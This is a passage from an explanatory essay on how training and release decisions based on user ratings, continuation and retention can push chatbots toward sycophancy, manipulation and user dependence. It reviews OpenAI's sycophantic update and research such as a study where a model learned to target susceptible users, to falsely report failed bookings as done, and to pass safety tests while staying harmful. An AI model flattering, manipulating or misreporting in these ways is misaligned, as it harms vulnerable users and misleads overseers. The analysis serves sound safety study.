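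Later evaluations mostly tested how ChatGPT handles people in distress. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said that changes it made that month had cut by 65% the replies that didn't fully follow its mental health guidelines. These results are encouraging, but a model could handle a crisis well and still tell a user that a mediocre business plan is brilliant. A journalist tested this everyday flattery in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, trying five ways to get ChatGPT to flatter, and came away less worried than the users who had complained, though five informal tests can't establish how often ChatGPT flatters people.

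Personal advice is still a weak point for ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's internal assessment. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report from November 2026 on a document that an OpenAI employee had shared. About 15% of conversations sought life advice, and nearly half of those, or about 7% of all conversations, concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. The company's researchers warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice could inflame emotions instead of resolving them. In such conversations, users usually give only their own side of the story and may well prefer a reply that agrees with them.

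OpenAI also still considers user preference when it evaluates safety changes. In 2026 it gave its models summaries of safety-relevant context from earlier in a conversation or from previous ones. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, this improved safe responses by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. OpenAI then checked whether the change made everyday replies worse, and found no meaningful user preference between the versions. Using preference data only to detect a loss of quality is more cautious than training on ratings, but the data could still count against a change that makes everyday replies more honest and less pleasant.

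### From "code orange" to "code red"

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, through an outside audience measurement company. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

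OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal emergency, over sycophancy in spring 2025 and another over growth in October. Turley wrote to employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

On December 1, 2025, Altman sent a "code red" memo calling for a surge of work on ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that OpenAI would delay other projects, such as AI agents and advertising. According to the Journal, Altman's top priority in the memo was to improve the model through "better use of user signals". As an example, he wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena."

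"Better" could include removing the biases that had spoiled the April update, and doesn't have to mean "more". The company told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and had adjusted its training to keep that feedback from having too much influence. However, Altman's example was a ranking based entirely on which answers people prefer. GPT-4o had already topped that ranking, and a model can rise in it by becoming either more useful or more agreeable.

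### Signals that choose the model

OpenAI has also used user signals to decide which model answers a question. GPT-5 came with a *router*, a program that sent easy messages to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons before answering. OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on when users switched models, how often they preferred the replies, and measured correctness. If a user gets a quick answer about tenancy law and then switches to the reasoning model, that switch can help train the router to send similar questions there. Because the training also uses measured correctness, it doesn't rely only on users' approval.

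Soon after launch, Altman said the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. But reasoning models could take minutes to answer. In December 2025 OpenAI turned the router off for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. A source told WIRED that the router had hurt daily active users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

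OpenAI gave different reasons. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports that the company wanted to give people more control over which model they used, and OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Reasoning also costs more to run, so the company would have saved money. These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence doesn't show which one led to the change.

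If the source is right, usage data favored faster answers over better ones here, and flattery played no part. Users dislike waiting, as Chai's test of delayed replies also showed. That annoyance immediately lowers the count of daily users, but a wrong answer may go unnoticed. The router had also sent messages showing signs of distress to models better suited to them. OpenAI said its new fast model now did well enough on safety tests to make up for the loss of that routing.

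OpenAI has since tied the default model more closely to what people pay. In October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna in ordinary chats, while Plus and most business users got GPT-6 Sol.

### A mistake or a predictable result?

OpenAI's posts describe a technical failure in which the company weakened a reward that had been working, lacked a test for the behavior that followed, and misread its A/B results. It reversed the update within days and promised that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The reaction to the update supports this account. OpenAI's most vocal users turned against it almost at once, so the flattery was bad for business as well as for users. The release of GPT-5 also supports it, because a company that cared only about daily use would probably not have released that model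 in the form it did.

Another explanation is that a company competing for daily users was likely to end up with something like HH eventually. On this view the thumbs reward was incidental, because OpenAI was already training on users' choices and comparing candidates by how often people returned. That would explain why GG was sycophantic too, and why the staff who objected lost the argument. It would also fit OpenAI's response to a study that its safety researchers ran with MIT, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that the idea was neglected for months that spring. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and insufficiently rigorous, which may have been a fair objection.

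The technical failure better explains why HH was so much worse than the version before it, but competition explains more of the decision to launch it. OpenAI's experts had told the company that something was wrong, but it released the model because users liked it. The lack of a release test for sycophancy also partly reflects the company's priorities. OpenAI had been measuring daily use since 2023 but still had no such test two years later, although its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

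The case for competition as the cause also has weaknesses. Much of it rests on accounts from anonymous employees, some of whom may have lost these disputes. The growth target and the "code red" memo came after the April update, so they can't have caused it. They do show that the pressure continued after OpenAI had seen the risk. Competition for users also doesn't always push toward flattery, since people leave a chatbot when they find out it has given them bad advice.

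If the main problem was a bad mix of rewards and a missing test, sycophancy should stay low now that OpenAI tests for it, even as the company makes more use of user signals. If the main problem was the pursuit of daily users, sycophancy should gradually return in forms that the tests don't cover, perhaps in relationship advice. A sycophancy score for each release, alongside the results of its A/B test for return visits, would help show which of these two readings is right. In June 2026 the attorneys general of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on both sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

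## Which signals reward influence over the user?

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and less to their immediate reactions. This change would discourage some kinds of influence but could encourage others, because influence can raise a signal in two ways.

A reply can sway the user's judgment of that same reply, as flattery does. A reward for a single message is enough to encourage this. A reply can also change the user's later state, for example by making them more attached to the chatbot or more certain they were wronged. The reward encourages this only if it counts something the user does afterwards, such as writing again or coming back.

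*Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for well-being, is mainly about the rating route. It argues that training favors replies that feel supportive in the moment, often because they agree with the user, even when they lead to worse outcomes later. It says this happens partly because developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into training signals. But a longer-term signal opens the state route if it measures how much people use the chatbot rather than how they are doing.

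### A worked example

Ana's question about whether to drop her friend can serve as a small decision process. The user is in a state $\theta_t$, either independent or attached. The chatbot gives a reply $a_t$, the developer records a reward $r$, and the user moves to a new state:

$$\theta_{t+1} \sim T(\theta_t, a_t) \qquad J_H = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(\theta_t, a_t)\right]$$

$T$ gives the probability of each new state, and $J_H$ is the expected total reward over $H$ replies. If $H$ is 1 and the reward is a rating of the reply, the user's next state doesn't affect the total.

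Suppose the chatbot can send one of two replies. The useful reply suggests finding out what the friend knew. Of the users who get it, 60% like it and all stay independent, with a 30% chance of returning each day. The reliance reply takes the user's side and promises to always be there. Only 50% of users like it, but 20% become attached, with an 80% chance of returning each day.

To isolate the effect of this one reply, assume that on every later visit the chatbot gives one useful reply, which 60% of users like, and that attachment lasts at least ten days. The expected number of visits over those ten days is

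$$\text{useful: } 10 \times 0.3 = 3.0 \qquad \text{reliance: } 10 \times (0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3) = 4.0$$

Adding the likes from those visits to the likes for the first reply gives $0.6 + 3.0 \times 0.6 = 2.4$ for the useful reply and $0.5 + 4.0 \times 0.6 = 2.9$ for the reliance reply.

| What the developer counts | Useful reply | Reliance reply |
|---|---|---|
| Likes for this reply | **0.60** | 0.50 |
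| Returns the next day | 0.30 | **0.40** |
| Visits over ten days | 3.0 | **4.0** |
| Total likes, including later visits | 2.4 | **2.9** |
| Likes per reply, including later visits | **0.60** | 0.58 |

The reply that encourages reliance scores lower on a single rating but higher on every signal that counts visits. It gets 0.1 fewer likes at the start and 0.06 more on each following day, so its total is higher by the second of those days.

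The last row shows that the choice between a total and an average can matter as much as the choice of signal. Extra visits bring more likes but also more replies, so the average doesn't reward them. Meta's heart experiment measured hearts per message, so bringing people back more often wouldn't have raised the result by itself, though it would have raised total hearts per week.

Now suppose that 70% of users like the reliance reply, because people enjoy hearing that they are right. It then also scores higher on the single rating, 0.7 to 0.6, and its total rises to 3.1. Shortening the horizon no longer helps, because the rating alone favors the reliance reply.

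A reward for visits favors whichever reply brings people back more, whatever the reason. Good advice also brings people back, so the reward doesn't always favor reliance. In the example, if the useful reply gave 25% of users a reason to return at the 80% rate, it would produce 4.25 visits and beat the reliance reply.

### What each signal rewards

| Signal | What can earn it besides a better reply | Main route | How easily a developer can credit one reply |
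|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Agreement, flattery, a confident final answer | Rating | Fairly easily, but mood and earlier replies interfere |
| Heart | Warmth, a farewell | Rating | As for thumbs, with more dependence on timing |
| Regeneration | Giving the user the line they hoped for | Rating | Most easily, by comparing two replies to one message |
| Continuation | A question, a provocation, an unfinished story | State, over minutes | Fairly easily, though people also leave for dinner |
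| Session length | The same, plus slow or confusing answers | State, over a conversation | Poorly |
| Retention | Attachment or habit | State, over days or weeks | Hardly at all |

A user gives a thumbs-up to one reply, but Han and colleagues point out that the rating might reflect the user's own messages or the chatbot's earlier replies.

Regeneration, like a side-by-side choice, compares replies to the same user at the same point in a conversation. Any attachment the user already has applies to all of those replies, so the signal largely avoids rewarding the chatbot for having created it. Regeneration can still reward influence, because a user who dislikes being contradicted can keep regenerating until the character agrees, and the app then records the agreeable reply as the better one.

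Continuation scores a single reply by whether the user sends another message. A reply that leaves someone angry or worried can prompt another message even if they disliked it. Session length adds up many such decisions. Chai's tests showed that the model that lengthens conversations most isn't necessarily the one that brings the most people back.

Retention is the signal closest to a lasting change in the user, good or bad, but it is also the hardest to trace to a particular reply. Recommender systems have the same difficulty. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), on recommending Pins (images saved on Pinterest), starts with an ideal reward of 1 if the user returns or stays active within a set time after a recommendation, and 0 otherwise. It then replaces this with rewards for behavior later in the user's activity. One is zero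 unless the user enters what the paper calls a "rabbit hole" of Pins. Such a substitute makes attribution easier, but if people return for several reasons, the developer has chosen which one to reward.

### Why hearts and continuation pull in opposite directions

People often send a heart when they end a conversation, so training for hearts taught Meta AI to say goodbye more and ask fewer questions. A goodbye is close to the worst possible reply when the reward is for keeping the conversation going, because most people don't answer it, and they are much more likely to answer a question.

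Heart ratings and continued conversation don't show whether a user stopped at a good time. Suppose Ana types that she should probably get some sleep. A chatbot trained on heart ratings would wish her a lovely night, even if she had one more thing to ask. A chatbot trained to keep the conversation going would bring up something new, or use a line like "Before you go", which *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) studies as a way to keep people from leaving.

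Rewarding continued conversation can also favor particular subjects. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in the logs it studied, a message expressing romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This is a correlation, and people who already planned to talk for a long time may be more likely to turn to romance. A reward model trained to predict conversation length would still learn the pattern.

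A developer could add the two rewards together, hoping that their biases cancel. Some mixture probably would balance their biases about when to end a conversation. But there is no reason to expect the same mixture to remove their other biases, and warm, intimate replies that don't include a goodbye might score well on both rewards.

### Longer and shorter horizons

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general version of Ana's example. In its model, $\theta$ is a person's *cognitive state*, which includes anything that affects how they judge the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. An AI influences someone if their cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. This definition covers teaching as well as manipulation.

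One of their examples is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. A recommender can show him one, which he rates at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. After $n$ recommendations, the total is

$$-100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2)$$

which is positive from the third recommendation on. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each given by Bob as he is at that moment, will therefore convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement pursue roughly this goal, since every click comes from the user's current self. A chatbot trained on total visits would too.

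A horizon of one doesn't necessarily protect Bob. If he rates the recommendation after the conspiracy theory has changed his mind, he judges it by his new beliefs and approves. Carroll and colleagues see standard RLHF as similar, because people judge a reply after reading it. A model can then earn a better rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. They cite sycophancy as a documented case of this influence through ratings.

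Researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer, and Carroll and colleagues explain why both sides are partly right. A longer horizon allows influence that takes several steps and gives it more time to increase reward, but it also captures drawbacks that appear later. In their clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user distrust the next recommendation. A system optimized for only one step always recommends clickbait, while one optimized over a longer horizon avoids it, at least until the final step. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons.

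They also prove a theorem for a simple setting with two cognitive states and no randomness, where the AI's influence on the person can't be reversed. If the best long-run average reward is higher after influence than without it, every optimal strategy over a long enough horizon influences the person, because the one-time loss of reward stays fixed while the gain keeps growing. Ana's example involves chance, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but the same reasoning does.

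If the gain from influence wears off, the result can reverse. In another of their examples, the reward from influence drops by one point at each step, and influence is the best strategy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. If each step were a day, influence would score best in a seven-day test like Meta's but not in a thirty-day test like Chai's.

The mathematics doesn't determine whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her when she is tired but welcomes the nudges once she has energy. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudges and object to the conspiracy theories. A log of visits doesn't reveal whether an attached user who says the chatbot improved their life is more like Diana or Bob.

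The paper compares eight possible goals for an AI whose actions change people. All eight either permit influence that seems wrong or are too cautious to be useful. The most cautious goal allows influence only if every version of the person prefers the outcome to having no AI at all. This protects Bob but forbids nudging Diana. The cases and their numbers are invented, so they prove that such failures are possible but don't show that they are common.

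### Does training on single replies keep the incentive hidden?

Meta trains its characters to write one reply at a time. A model trained this way can still learn to change users if the reward for each reply takes into account what users do later. If the reward is only a rating of that reply, the model mostly can't learn this, because its training doesn't include users' later behavior.

For example, a developer could train a model to predict how often a user will visit over the ten days after a given reply, and always send the reply with the highest prediction. Although this system chooses one reply at a time, it would pick the reliance reply, with 4.0 predicted visits against 3.0. Carroll and colleagues show that the method becomes more powerful when the developer repeatedly deploys the chatbot, collects new data and retrains the predictor. In the first round, the predictions are based on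 the old chatbot writing all the later replies. In the next, they are based on what the new chatbot does, so an early reply can get credit for preparing a later one.

This is a standard method in reinforcement learning called policy iteration. With accurate predictions, it produces the same strategy as planning over the whole period. The effective horizon is then the longest one in the signal, about ten minutes for Meta's continuation model and a month for day-30 retention. The researchers caution that predictions are often poor in practice and that users change for other reasons, which offers some protection for now.

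Selecting among models can also reveal a hidden incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, distinguishes between whether a behavior would improve performance, whether a given training method would discover this, and whether the trained system actually behaves that way. Short-sighted training can keep the model from discovering the incentive without removing it. Changing the training method can then reveal the incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

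One test of this used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current score by half a point and raises its score on the next turn by a full point. A program trained only on its current score should therefore never cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did.

The researchers then trained a population of such programs and regularly replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best. Programs that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and spread. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent selection. Cooperation in this test corresponds to the reliance reply, since each is a small sacrifice that improves later conditions for the program that made it.

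Selection after every turn also produced cooperation, although it should have been too quick to catch a delayed benefit. This is probably because a program that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated on the previous turn, so its current score already includes the reward for that earlier cooperation. Q-learning, a common learning method, had the same problem without any selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time despite being set to ignore future rewards.

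Something similar could happen with chat ratings. If weeks of flattery have made users attached to a chatbot, and attached users rate generously, a flattering reply today will get likes that are partly due to the earlier flattery. A reward model could attribute those likes entirely to today's reply.

The team also simulated a news recommender whose choices affect both readers' interests and which readers stay. Adding selection made the recommender more accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Selection reduced these changes compared with ordinary training when accuracy was low, and increased them only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that a system has to be fairly capable to exploit this incentive. Because the researchers built the recommender's effects on readers into the simulation, the results provide little evidence of how strongly real recommenders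 change people.

The simulation also shows that a signal can improve without any user changing their mind. If independent users leave and attached users stay, the remaining users are more attached on average, and attached users give most of the next round of ratings.

### Does A/B testing bring the long horizon back?

Choosing releases by retention is the same kind of selection. Suppose a company trains two chatbots on single ratings, and by accident one tends to send useful replies and the other reliance replies. The company then gives each to a group of users and releases the one that more people return to. If 30% of one group and 40% of the other return the next day, as in Ana's example, about 350 users per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The company releases the reliance chatbot, although its training never rewarded return visits.

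The A/B test works because it measures the combined effect of all the replies a user receives. If the ten-point difference came equally from sixty replies, measuring the effect of just one would take more than a million users per group. Retention can therefore work well for choosing between models even when it is nearly useless for training them.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by constantly moving their programs between copies of the environment, so that each program's sacrifices mostly benefited another. This reduced cooperation almost to its original level in the simple tests, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to move users between models every day. The company could then not measure either model's retention, because that requires keeping people with the same model, which also lets the model benefit from the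 attachment it creates.

One objection is that a release decision carries too little information to teach a model an elaborate plan for making people dependent. A choice between two models conveys at most one bit, and a choice among eight at most three. A release decision can only select from behavior that the candidates already have.

This is a good reason to doubt that A/B tests alone could produce skilled manipulation. It is less reassuring about ordinary clinginess, which models can pick up from human writing and other parts of their training. If one of the candidate models is clingy, a single decision is enough to release it, as happened when OpenAI chose HH.

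Small effects can also add up over successive releases. If a company picks the better of two models on some signal, the chosen model is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean on that signal. If the signal has a correlation of 0.3 with a tendency to encourage reliance (a figure invented for illustration), each choice raises that tendency by about 0.17 standard deviations. Eight such releases, as many as Meta made in the nine months after launching its characters, would raise it by about 1.4 standard deviations, or by under 0.5 if the correlation were 0.1. Both totals assume that each new pair of candidates varies as much as the last and that nobody corrects the drift.

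Companies also make many more choices than releases. Nie and colleagues chose training methods this way too, and each such choice affects every later version. Chai has evaluated dozens of models a day, though it judged them by which replies users chose, not by retention. However, companies rarely select on a single measure. OpenAI, for example, could have rejected HH for its tone.

Training on single replies protects against long-term influence only if the company doesn't undo that protection when choosing what to release. It doesn't address influence that models learn from ratings, where the evidence comes from experiments on what people reward and what models learn from those rewards.

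## Do users reward influence, and do models learn to exert it?

A model can learn to influence users through ratings only if people rate influential replies highly and training finds those replies. Researchers have mostly used real people to test the first condition and simulated people to test the second.

### Higher ratings for agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied situations much like Ana's question about her friend. In their live experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to a preprint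 with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They read one reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows the difference approval made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
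|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approval also increased people's trust in the adviser's competence and integrity. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the AI less, but the label did not clearly affect how much the reply changed their judgment.

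The effect on ratings was modest. The 0.46-point gap in the live chat is about a third of a standard deviation, as estimated from the published margin of error. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the approving version would give a higher rating than a random user of the disapproving version about 59% of the time. That difference is hard to notice in a few conversations, but a reward model trained on millions of ratings would easily learn it.

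The experiments had no neutral chatbot because, the researchers explain, participants often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap could therefore reflect people's dislike of being scolded. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who became more confident may have been right. Participants said they would ask again, but the researchers did not observe whether they did.

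Real ratings show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over personal decisions, for example by scripting every message to a romantic interest. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

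This comparison is observational, and people who ask a chatbot for help with a personal crisis may be more grateful for any reply than people who ask for help with a spreadsheet. Still, the ratings can miss later regret. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wished they hadn't, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Misleading replies can earn good ratings too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The researchers allowed the model to lie. Participants found it more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory, and they trusted AI more afterward. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, but the ratings alone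 would not have pushed it toward accuracy.

### Long conversations among people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* linked romantic messages to longer conversations. It used 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A Gemini model labeled each message for features such as romantic interest, and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 78% of a checked sample.

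The researchers then predicted how much of a conversation was still to come after each message. In simplified form, their regression is

$$\log M_i = \alpha + \beta c_i + \gamma p_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $M_i$ is the number of messages remaining after message $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the message has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is its relative position in the conversation. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are estimated from the data, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The feature multiplies the predicted number of remaining messages by $e^\beta$, which was more than 2 for romantic interest. For example, if the regression predicts 40 more messages after an ordinary message halfway through a conversation, it predicts more than 80 after a romantic one at the same point. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also preceded longer conversations, apparently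 by more than 50%, though the paper's wording is unclear.

These are only correlations, so they can't show that romance or claims of sentience kept people talking. Users helped set the tone, since the chatbot was much more likely to express romantic interest within three messages after a user did. The researchers widened their margins of error to account for similarities among one person's messages, but this adjustment alone doesn't control for differences between people. With only 19 participants, a few heavy users could account for much of the association.

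The sample is also unusual by design. Many participants came from a support group, some had appeared in news stories about chatbot delusions, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study had no comparison group of people who had long or romantic conversations without coming to harm. It is good evidence of what happened in these cases, but it can't show how romance affects the average user's session.

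### Training on simulated users

The main experiment on what models learn from such feedback is now two years old. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, on feedback from other language models playing the users. Some simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Others asked political questions that revealed their views, wanted advice on whether to try something risky, or asked for help booking a ticket. The booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this.

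The training method, *Kahneman-Tversky optimization* (KTO), is related to direct preference optimization but doesn't need pairs of replies. It uses individual replies marked good or bad, so it can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers selected the conversations with especially good or bad feedback. They then trained the model to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely, and used the updated model in the next round.

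The original model behaved well in almost all of these situations, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and theft, agreeing with extreme political views, and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through.

In that version, every user rewarded bad behavior. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward it. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to encourage the 2% and still gave the other 98% sound advice. It could also learn to target susceptible users when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished them.

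The arithmetic explains why so few users are enough. The model's average reward is

$$J = 0.98\,J_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.02\,J_{\text{susceptible}}$$

If the model treated everyone alike, harmful advice would normally lose it far more reward from the 98% than it gained from the 2%. Once it can tell the groups apart, it can gain reward from the 2% without losing any from the 98%. A smaller group makes this harder to learn but doesn't remove the incentive. In a real app, the model could tell users apart from the conversation itself or from the chatbot's memory of earlier ones.

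Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The model therefore looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering the conversations.** They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but the model could still learn bad behavior from borderline cases that got through. In the booking task, it stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking customers out of their trips, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

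The public tests also did not detect the targeted version, in which only 2% of therapy users were susceptible. The trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original.

The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful advice and the model can identify them. It doesn't show how many real users reward such advice, since the researchers wrote this behavior into the simulation. The thumbs ratings from Claude users make it more plausible that some do. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding answers. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a real case involving thumbs ratings. Users noticed it within days because it flattered people so widely, and a model that flattered only a susceptible few would be much harder to catch.

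The experiment also did not show that models learn to influence people over a long period. Most of the training covered one or two exchanges. Training on up to ten was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The results therefore support the concern about ratings much more than the concern about attachment that develops over weeks.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot that tries to influence people may still fail to do so in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a ChatGPT-like app and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. They instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject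 came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

| | Eight covert weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The second result is consistent with other experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that such results have not carried over to the real world.

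One reason is that persuasive conversations are rare. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics, and 40% of the group never encountered it. When it did come up, the chatbot typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity isn't the full explanation, though, because Velez and colleagues still estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations after adjusting for who had received the arguments.

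The comparison somewhat overstates the difference in lasting influence, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. In a separate test on the same app, about 60% of a shift in attitudes toward social media remained three weeks later, and the gap would still be large if the open conversation's effect faded by a similar amount.

The covert group also said they were less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it, though the difference was small, about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Their actual use did not clearly fall, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. In a real app, a retention signal might therefore discourage covert persuasion. Ratings might discourage open persuasion more than covert persuasion, because a reward model used as a stand-in for users' preferences scored the covert replies 0.41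 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones.

This finding is reassuring about a company that quietly instructs its chatbot to promote a policy, but it is much less informative about attachment or reliance. A chatbot can be warm or agreeable in almost every reply, whereas it can argue about basic income only when the subject comes up. The chatbot in this study also argued against people's beliefs, while a sycophantic one tells them what they want to hear. It followed a fixed instruction, but a model trained on user signals could drop tactics that annoyed people and keep those that worked.

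### A month with a warmer chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested attachment more directly. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

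People enjoyed the warm versions less over time. On a 100-point scale, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Averaged over the month, however, people with a warm version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and relied on the chatbot slightly more. The sadness grew mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. By the end, people with a warm version were also 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

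The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Such a person might rate the chatbot lower but return to it more often. First-session ratings would overestimate how much people enjoy a warm chatbot after a month, while people might keep returning to it more than to a cold one even as their enjoyment fades. The study couldn't test whether people would return more often, because participants talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule.

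Users' enjoyment and attachment both peaked when warmth was set about halfway between the model's normal behavior and the warmest version, so these signals would probably not push a chatbot toward ever greater warmth. But when the researchers placed models released in 2025 on the same scale, the median was 0.28, still below the peak at 0.5.

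## What tactics do chat apps use to keep people talking?

In the month-long warmth experiment, researchers set when people talked to their chatbot, but a commercial app has to get people to come back each time. It can use features that people design, such as notifications, streaks, paywalls and scripted characters, as well as messages the chatbot writes, such as a plea not to leave. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) uses the term *LLM dark patterns* for manipulative or deceptive strategies in the conversation itself, rather than in the buttons and menus around it. A chatbot could learn to plead from a training signal without anyone intending it, whereas a company chooses its notifications deliberately.

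### Why return visits are worth money

Suppose an app charges $p$ dollars a month and a share $s$ of its subscribers renew each month. The expected revenue from one new subscriber is

$$p\,(1 + s + s^2 + \dots) = \frac{p}{1-s}$$

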